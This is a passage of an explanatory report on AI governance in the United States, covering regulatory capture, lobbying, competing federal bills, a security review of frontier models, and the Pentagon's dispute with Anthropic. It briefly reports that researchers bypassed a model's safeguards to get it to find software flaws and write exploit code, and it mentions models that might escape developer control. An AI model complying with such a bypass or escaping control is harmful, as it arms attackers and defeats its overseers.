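| Common pool with repeat checks | An administrator, partly by lot | A levy on developers | Gujarat's experimental system, funded there by the researchers | It needs legal backing and enough qualified evaluators |

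## Protecting public regulators from lobbying and capture

Any rule that an AI company can't opt out of, such as a levy to pay evaluators, needs a public body to enforce it. Once that body's officials can delay a launch worth billions of dollars, the company has as much reason to pressure them as it had to pressure its own reviewers. If the pressure keeps succeeding, the result is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public.

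### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries tend to obtain regulation that favours them, because a few companies share the gains while millions of people share the losses. Suppose that each year a weaker safety rule earns one AI company $500 million and costs each of 300 million Americans $5. The public loses three times what the company gains, but the company will hire lobbyists, and hardly anyone will spend time opposing the rule to save $5.

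Regulators also depend on companies for information. In a model that Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole published in 1991, an agency may find evidence that a company wants hidden. The agency can hide the evidence but can't fabricate any, and the company can reward it for staying silent. In a simplified version, silence is worth *G* to the company, but only a fraction *k* of that reaches the officials, since bribes are illegal and favours such as a later job are an inefficient substitute. The officials will report honestly only if the government rewards them with at least *k* × *G*. By the earlier break-even calculation, a six-week hold could cost Anthropic about $0.8 billion in revenue. Even if *k* is only 1%, the reward would have to be $8 million for each finding, and no government pays its inspectors that much. It is cheaper to reduce the value of one official's silence, for example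 by sending the same evidence to two agencies.

In AI, the government may struggle to get the evidence at all. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. The US government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), work under voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI also describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, a role that seems to conflict with its job of finding fault.

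Officials may be lenient with a company they hope to work for. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that American patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that these patents tended to be lower quality. Researchers could measure this because examiners make thousands of comparable decisions. An AI regulator might make ten a year, so a similar bias could go unnoticed for a long time.

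The regulator's budget gives companies another opening, whether they pay it fees or lobby the legislators who fund it.

Capture can also happen without anyone offering regulators anything. James Kwak, a law professor who studied how banks were regulated before the 2008 crisis, called this cultural capture. Regulators adopt an industry's views because they see its people as members of their own group, admire them, or meet them often. An AI official with friends at a leading lab may find its arguments more sensible than those of a campaigner the official has never met. Cooling-off rules and bans on gifts do little to prevent this.

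### Telling capture from ordinary influence

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss complain that people often allege capture when a regulator merely does something they dislike. They ask anyone who alleges capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this shift and acted in a way that could plausibly have caused it.

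The fight over state AI laws shows how demanding the test for capture is. In 2025 much of the technology industry supported a ten-year federal ban on such laws, with nothing to replace them. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* reports that the Senate removed the ban from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. The industry intended to change policy and tried to, but it failed, so this wasn't capture.

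A draft White House executive order of November 2025 then proposed a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, partly for interfering with interstate commerce. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI preemption* points out that this provision closely resembled an idea the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had published in September. In December the White House issued an order against state AI regulation. This comes closer to capture, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the firm caused the order. Many people with nothing to gain also prefer a single national rule to separate state rules.

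Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the benefit of regulation. Most real cases are probably weak, and a weakly captured regulator is worth repairing rather than abolishing.

### Lobbying by AI companies

AI companies' spending on lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic's spending rose from $720,000 to slightly more than $3 million over the same period. Meta spent about $26 million in 2025, though it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

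The sums going into election campaigns are now much larger. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict AI rules, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its biggest donors included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI rules, and Meta was reportedly preparing to spend $65 million on state elections.

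By comparison, a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, the government's main AI testing body, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The bill is meant to strengthen CAISI, but this funding would be less than a single campaign group raised in a year.

These figures measure effort, not success, and they include money spent on opposing goals. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies influence policy. In 15 of the interviews, the experts described companies influencing which issues policymakers take up. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and control of information in nine. The experts mostly feared that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or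 rules that favoured some goals over others.

The opinions of seventeen interviewees can't show how often capture happens, and the interviews took place before the campaign groups appeared. But the interviews suggest that a law restricting only lobbyists' meetings and donations would miss much of the influence. A company that funds the research on what counts as dangerous may have less need to lobby the officials who read it.

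### Splitting promotion from safety

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had the conflicting jobs of helping private companies build nuclear power stations and deciding whether those stations were safe. By the early 1970s, some of its own researchers doubted that the emergency cooling systems would work, and critics accused its leaders of playing down these doubts. In 1974, Congress abolished the commission and made a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responsible for safety and another agency responsible for promoting nuclear power.

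The split didn't change everyone's outlook, since many of the same people moved to the NRC. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission found signs that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC's work.

A later case resembled a release decision even more closely. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of December so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner wanted to wait, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a steel lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner money. The NRC had by then operated for more than 25 years without a duty to promote nuclear power.

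Critics also say the NRC is too cautious because it is responsible only for safety and gets no credit for the electricity that a new reactor would produce. In 2024 Congress told the agency to revise its mission so that regulation would not needlessly limit the benefits of nuclear power.

Separating regulation from promotion is still worthwhile, since it at least spares officials from having to promote the product they judge. The main federal AI bills would instead let the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to help American business grow, stop a model or ask a court to stop it. Commerce has experience blocking sales because it also runs export controls, but its secretary would have to weigh a stop order against the department's main purpose.

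### Removal protection after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Fixed terms and protection from dismissal are the traditional defence against political pressure. Commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had both, serving seven-year terms. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of the grounds the law required, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). The majority held that people who exercise the president's power must answer to the president, who may therefore dismiss them at will. It overruled the 1935 decision that had allowed protection from dismissal.

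Members of dozens of similar commissions have probably lost their protection too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the court upheld the protection of the Federal Reserve's governors because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator has no such tradition, so Congress can't simply give it a central bank's independence. Other countries can still protect their regulators.

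Congress still has some weaker tools. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress can require Senate approval of appointments, set procedures that an agency must follow, and require a minimum number of members or more than a bare majority for any decision. If the president's party holds three of five seats, a rule that four must agree gives the other party a say.

Requiring a minimum number of members for an AI commission to act protects safety only if companies need the commission's consent to release a model. A president who dismisses enough members to put the commission below that minimum then also blocks releases, and companies will press for replacements. If models can be released unless the commission orders a stop, the same dismissals leave it unable to stop any of them.

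### Budgets, careers and meetings

A regulator with its own income doesn't need yearly budget approval from legislators whom companies lobby, but a hostile agency head or a determined majority in Congress can still cut its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of the yearly budget, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 a new acting head declined to take the next payment, and that summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

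Fees from AI companies would give regulators steadier funding than yearly grants. Fees work best when the law sets the amount and companies can't bargain over review deadlines in return, which drug companies did with the FDA.

Cooling-off periods limit what officials can do after they leave. For a year, a senior American official may not lobby their former agency, but may work for a company it regulates. Senior bank examiners face a stricter rule. For a year after leaving, they can't take a job with a large bank they recently examined. An AI regulator could copy the examiners' rule, but it might struggle to hire. Even if the government paid former officials their old salary during that year, someone who earned $200,000 in government and could earn $1 million at a lab would give up $800,000. If 20 people left each year, paying their salaries would cost $4 million, or 4% of the budget proposed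 for CAISI.

Publishing contacts between officials and companies is the cheapest remedy. People who lobby the Federal Communications Commission about many of its pending rules must file a summary of each meeting, usually within two business days, and anyone can read it. Officials can still listen to companies, but outsiders can compare what a company asked for with what the regulator did next, which gives them the evidence they need for Carpenter and Moss's third question. For AI, the published contacts should include meetings with ministers and White House staff, who can pass on a company's wishes without the regulator meeting the company.

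### The White House accord

The current American arrangement relies mostly on companies to police themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page accord. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists its four layers:

| Layer | Who chooses the people | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models in training and use | The company | Anyone without a stake in the launch |
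| An internal team that checks the controls | The company | Protection for staff who object |
| An independent outside auditor | The company | A rule against shopping for a lenient one |
| An independent committee of the board | The company's board | A duty to tell anyone outside |

A company that took all four layers seriously would be safer, but each layer depends on people the company picks. The accord is also voluntary, and it mentions turning the commitments into law only as something that may make sense "over time".

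The government's conduct around the accord shows why political pressure matters as much as lobbying. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that Trump had threatened companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow AI development. The morning after the signing, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson revealed an investigation into several of the signatories. Days later, Trump appointed him to a task force that manages the government's relations with those companies. An FTC official said "we need to win" the AI race.

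The investigation may be justified, since it concerns harm to consumers. But a company under investigation has reason to please the administration, which wants speed. A regulator can therefore push for unsafe releases even if no company has captured it.

### Two bills and the power to stop a model

Two detailed proposals were circulating in Congress by the autumn. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives in July. OpenAI supports it. Anthropic privately gave its own draft to a few congressional offices, and the draft leaked in October.

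Both bills apply to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and both require an "imminent" risk before the government can stop a model. They differ mainly in how hard it is to get a stop order:

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The commerce secretary | A federal judge in Washington, if the commerce secretary asks |
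| What the government must show at first | A preliminary finding of imminent risk | Imminent risk, with an explanation of how and when the harm could happen, and proof that nothing milder would work |
| How long the order lasts | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | 45 days, with the whole case to prove again |
| How courts treat the government's view | They overturn a final order only if it is unreasonable or unlawful | The judge decides afresh |

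Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks the brake in Anthropic's draft would be very hard to use. The draft defines imminent as "present or impending", and he finds it unclear whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction next year would qualify. The FRONTIER Act uses the same words, so it has the same problem. A court could read them broadly, because they require the risk to be present, not the disaster. Congress could settle the question by stating a probability.

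Anthropic has a serious reason for wanting a judge involved. The Trump administration banned it from Pentagon work in February. In June, export-law restrictions forced it to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act and pointed out that emergency powers are among the easiest for a president to abuse against a company the president dislikes. Under the FRONTIER Act, a hostile secretary could stop a launch for up to 45 days, slightly longer than the six-week hold in the break-even calculation, before a court could review the order on anything but constitutional grounds.

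But a judge protects only against a secretary who acts too readily. Under either bill, a secretary won over by the industry or the president can do nothing. The FRONTIER Act requires outside assessors to report an imminent risk to the secretary within 72 hours. The secretary must give written reasons for a final order, publish the order and notify Congress, but the Act doesn't require the secretary to explain a refusal to issue one. Requiring the secretary to publish reasons within, say, 14 days of each warning would make inaction as visible as action.

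Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general go to the Washington court as well, so that one reluctant official couldn't block every case, the same reason for sending evidence to two agencies. Both bills would instead override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise that part of its draft. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, on thezvi, quotes him as wanting states to keep a role in standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut down a model.

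The FRONTIER Act protects assessors from commercial pressure better than it protects officials. The biggest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, must hire a licensed assessor. The assessor sends each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't soften it first. Assessors have a reason to be strict because they can lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately protected. But developers still choose and pay their assessors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in Gujarat.

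The new under secretary who licenses them would have no fixed term, and the bill adds no cooling-off period or duty to publish meetings. The under secretary could raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that bring companies under the act. Lobbyists could therefore gain from every review of the thresholds, while safety campaigners could at best keep them from rising.

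Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible.

### A standards body run by the companies

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for AI in July 2026. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which US brokers regulate themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since begun to build such a body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they would fund. It would coordinate pre-release tests and incident reports.

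Such a body could hire experts at industry salaries and update its tests faster than a ministry can. But Austin points out that FINRA works only because the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, and the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA. The AI body has no such overseer, and a company that disliked its findings could leave.

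FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so no single firm can leave it short of money. If three companies funded the AI body equally, it would lose a third of its budget if one left.

Even with a government overseer, self-regulation has had mixed results. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. About half of those caught lost their jobs, but 44% of that group found another job in the industry within a year.

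Companies can also pack a standards body with their own voters. In the early 1980s, a proposed change to a widely used fire-safety code would have allowed plastic pipe for electrical wiring. American makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the change at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. A jury later found that the steel pipe makers had broken antitrust law, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in 1988. An AI standards body should limit the votes of people paid by any developer, and a public agency should approve its rules.

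### Antitrust limits on agreed slowdowns

Competing companies that agree to delay their products may break antitrust law. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). The subscribers will have to show an actual agreement, because under American law it isn't enough that rivals said or did similar things.

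Good intentions might not make an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that competition itself was too dangerous. The association had banned its members from bidding against one another on price because low bids might lead to unsafe buildings. A pact to pause all frontier training looks uncomfortably similar. Sharing test methods or warning one another about a flaw is much safer legally, since neither keeps a product off the market.

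The White House accord commits its signatories to meet regularly to set standards. Austin calls this something like a soft antitrust waiver, but one that the administration could withdraw from any company whose caution it disliked. Such a waiver also can't stop private lawsuits. Dario Amodei has asked for a narrow formal waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman has said safety work doesn't need to wait for one.

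The safest legal route is for the government to order the delay, because companies that obey a binding public rule aren't making a private agreement. They may also lobby together for such a rule. The quality of the regulator therefore matters more, since companies that can't lawfully agree among themselves to slow down will need it to order them to.

### When safety rules help incumbents

Companies may also ask for regulation because it hurts their rivals. The draft executive order of November 2025 blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the newsletter amuseonx, argues that if only a handful of assessors qualify and each appointment takes months, a new company could run out of money while it waits.

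Rules can favour big companies even when nobody intends them to. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that after Europe's data protection law took effect, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers, and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share.

The FRONTIER Act partly avoids this because only developers with billions in revenue need a licensed assessor, so its heaviest costs fall on the companies that supposedly want it as a barrier. A firm that grows past the threshold would still have to find an assessor within 90 days, and its bigger rivals may already have booked the good ones. The bill requires a yearly official study of whether there are enough assessors and how independent they are. Congress could also let a company keep operating under temporary conditions if no assessor is free, as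 long as it doesn't release anything more dangerous in the meantime.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, would have government agencies rather than private assessors review the most advanced models. A shortage of private assessors would then no longer affect new companies, but they would depend on the government having enough experts.

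## Reviewing models through defence and intelligence bodies

Defence and intelligence agencies seem better protected from commercial pressure than a department that promotes business or a standards body that companies fund. Their officials don't earn more when a model sells, and they are used to refusing security clearances and weapons exports. Unlike a company, they can compare a model's abilities with classified intelligence about what hostile governments can already do. A company also finds it harder to lobby against an agency's findings when it hasn't seen them.

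The United States has been trying out this kind of review since June 2026. Its security officials have been willing to hold back valuable products, but they also want to use them.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026 but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. The order he signed on 2 June was narrower than the earlier version, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). If these reports are right, companies weakened the security review before it began.

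*Executive Order 14409* (2026) puts three departments in charge of the review: the Treasury, the Pentagon acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency. The NSA, which spies on foreign communications and defends the government's most sensitive networks, has the most important role.

A developer can first ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The agencies use classified tests to measure how well the model can hack, and the NSA's director decides whether it is above a classified threshold. The director has to consult White House advisers and other agencies but doesn't need their agreement. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.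 These partners are meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure, so they can repair their systems before attackers get a similar tool.

Under the order, the 30 days are counted back from the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait longer. News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release.

Every step is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using this section to create a licence requirement. Trump probably couldn't have made the steps compulsory on his own. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit would need a new law or an existing legal power, and the order cites neither.

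The tests assess only hacking, so a model wouldn't count as covered just because it could help someone make a pathogen or might escape its developer's control. The order also provides no new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that big developers might decline to take part and that the review might be too short to find the risks.

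The NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no qualified outsider able to catch a mistake.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the detailed framework by the beginning of August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House presented it on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Industry had sent back changes to an earlier draft, but people at the meeting couldn't scan or photograph the final text. They now rely essentially on their memory of it, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

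The order classifies the tests and the threshold but not the framework, so withholding the framework was the White House's choice. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an official saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

| Question | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those with advanced hacking abilities, as judged by the NSA's director | The tests and the threshold |
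| How long does a review last? | Up to 30 days | When the 30 days start, and whether officials can extend them |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners" | The list and the criteria for joining it |
| What follows a bad result? | The order creates no licence requirement | What officials will ask for, and under which legal power |
| Who learns the result? | Neither side has to publish it | Most of the companies taking part |

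In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies in the programme (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Altman has said that OpenAI submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive" (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI, the government's civilian testers, to stop publishing their assessments, which had been another source of information for the public (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*).

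Companies are still involved in the process despite this secrecy. A few large ones helped to edit the rules and know roughly what they require, but Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry didn't know the thresholds or who the trusted partners were. Smaller developers that haven't seen the thresholds can't prepare for them.

Five Democratic senators asked for an unclassified explanation of the White House AI framework in August. More than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked for the framework itself in September (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026).

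### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and a small group of organisations that defend computer systems got Mythos 5, which had fewer. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

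According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and also builds its own models. The researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards, getting it to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

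Anthropic reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access to Fable the next day.

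Few reviewers inside a company could have stopped its best product three days after launch. The Commerce Department did so despite the lost sales, which is good evidence that security concerns can outweigh commercial ones in government, but much weaker evidence of good judgement. The only detailed account comes from Anthropic, which had a strong reason to play down the danger, but the government hasn't published its own. A rule that officials must first test a reported technique on other public models might have prevented the shutdown or given the government a better reason for it.

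Officials were also vague about what they wanted from Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. He may simply have meant fixing the bypass. But "US interests" could include almost anything, and because the government hasn't published its standard, nobody can check whether Fable meets it.

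Anthropic doesn't dispute that governments need the power to block unsafe models. It wants the law to set a process in which a company can see the evidence.

### GPT-5.6, customer by customer

Two weeks later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 faced a softer restriction when two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science policy, asked the company to limit the launch. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month and had judged it below the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

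About 20 companies got access to GPT‑5.6 Sol on 26 June. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it had shared the participants' names with the government. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told staff in a memo that officials were approving access "customer by customer". On 8 July the administration cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly.

OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government force a rival to switch off its best models. Think tanks that otherwise disagree about AI policy agree that the programme isn't voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only", and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes a de facto licensing regime that companies can't avoid.

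An informal request can leave a company worse off than a formal order, because the company may have no written reasons to answer and no decision to challenge in court. Officials can also hold back a model this way without having to defend the choice publicly.

The request also gave officials power over OpenAI's customers. The first 20 companies could use the new model almost two weeks before most of their competitors. De Mooy wrote in August that roughly 100 organisations had early access to frontier models, though the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival his family has invested in. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But early access is worth money, so companies will lobby for a place on the list, and a secret list makes that lobbying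 harder to detect.

Sudden restrictions can also lead customers to switch to foreign models. The five senators warned that businesses and governments might choose Chinese models if American ones could disappear without warning, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Switching would weaken the safety case for a restriction if the Chinese models were equally dangerous and had fewer safeguards.

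### The Pentagon and Anthropic in court

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic began over what the military could do with Claude. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies, including Anthropic. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that Anthropic asked for two exceptions during later negotiations. It didn't want Claude to run fully autonomous weapons, because it considered current models too unreliable, and it opposed using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

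The federal ban on Anthropic's models and the supply-chain label both followed on 27 February 2026. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also told military contractors not to do business with the company. The Pentagon applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
| Decision | 27 August, for Anthropic | 25 September, for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
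| Main reason | The Pentagon had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and administrative law | The Pentagon had enough evidence that Anthropic might restrict Claude's military uses |
| Effect | Blocked one designation and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Lets the Pentagon remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

The judges in Washington accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They held that the law was concerned with what Anthropic did to Claude, whatever its motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her argument that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" wasn't the kind of risk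 the law covered.

The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after installation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court still found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any developer, and developers need to be able to send updates to repair dangerous flaws.

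Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

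### Reviewers who are also customers

The Pentagon objected to restrictions that Anthropic considered a safety measure. The objection may have been fair, since a military can't easily rely on a tool that might refuse an order. But a body that wants models to follow its orders will find it hard to judge impartially whether a model refuses too little.

The NSA has a similar conflict of interest. Three days after the June order, Trump signed a second document telling security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service. The NSA was already using such models. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 that month amid the supply-chain dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*).

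A model that hacks well enough to be dangerous is also useful to an agency that hacks. During a 30-day review, the NSA could use it to find flaws in foreign systems before anyone else had the model. Security officials may therefore favour keeping a model for themselves and a few partners over releasing it to everyone or stopping its use. Sometimes that will also be the safest choice for the public, but the agency would have reason to prefer it even when it isn't.

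One remedy is to separate the people who use such tools from those who judge them. In 2013 a group of experts appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defensive and spying directorates in 2016, then created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. That directorate would be better suited to reviewing AI models than the NSA's hackers, but both answer to the same director, who makes the final decision.

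### Deciding whether to reveal a software flaw

The US government already has a procedure for this kind of conflict. When an agency finds a software flaw unknown to the maker, it can tell the maker so the flaw gets fixed, or keep it secret and use it to break into an adversary's computers, which leaves everyone else who uses the software exposed. Since about 2010, agencies have made this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the current rules for the process in November 2017.

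An agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. A secretariat at the NSA tells the other member agencies within one business day, and those with an interest have five business days to agree or object. If any object, experts from the agencies have seven business days to find a compromise. An unresolved case goes to a board that meets monthly. The board takes a majority vote if it can't reach consensus, and a losing agency can appeal the vote to the National Security Council.

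The board has ten members, from the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce departments, the CIA, the White House budget office and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Commerce and the Treasury can speak for businesses that would suffer from an attack, while the CIA and the Pentagon (which includes the NSA) can explain what they would lose by disclosing the flaw. Under the rules, members must consider how widely people use the software, how much damage an attacker could do, and whether users would install a repair. They weigh these against the flaw's value for spying, law enforcement and military operations. They must also consider the harm to American companies and foreign alliances if people learned that the government had kept the flaw secret.

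Members must estimate how likely it is that someone else will find the flaw. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, a research organisation, put the chance at 5.7% a year, while Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris put it at 15% to 20%. If the rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a flaw during five years of secrecy is about 25% at 5.7% a year (1 − 0.943⁵) and about 56% at 15%. AI models that search for flaws have probably raised the rate since then.

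A mistake can do great harm. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after someone had stolen its tool for exploiting the flaw. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In April a group of hackers published the tool, and in May other attackers used it to spread the WannaCry ransomware to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The ransomware disrupted hospitals across England.

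In 2016, two former White House officials, Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, proposed moving the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security, because the NSA also benefits from keeping flaws secret. Agencies can avoid the process by buying a hacking tool without the right to see how it works. The FBI gave that reason in 2016 for not submitting the flaw that a contractor had used to unlock a terrorist's iPhone.

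The published figures reveal very little. The NSA announced in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not how long it had used them before disclosing them. Congress later required yearly reports with an unclassified count of disclosures. The count for 2023 was 39, including ten flaws that the board had first considered in an earlier year. Since the government didn't publish the number it kept secret, nobody outside the government can calculate what share it disclosed.

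Even so, this process has features that the AI review appears to lack. Agencies with different interests each have a vote, a losing agency can appeal, and each year the board reconsiders every flaw it keeps. Under the June order, the NSA's director must consult other officials about whether a model is covered but can ignore all their advice. The White House could give this decision to a similar board without publishing anything secret.

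### The Pentagon's test office

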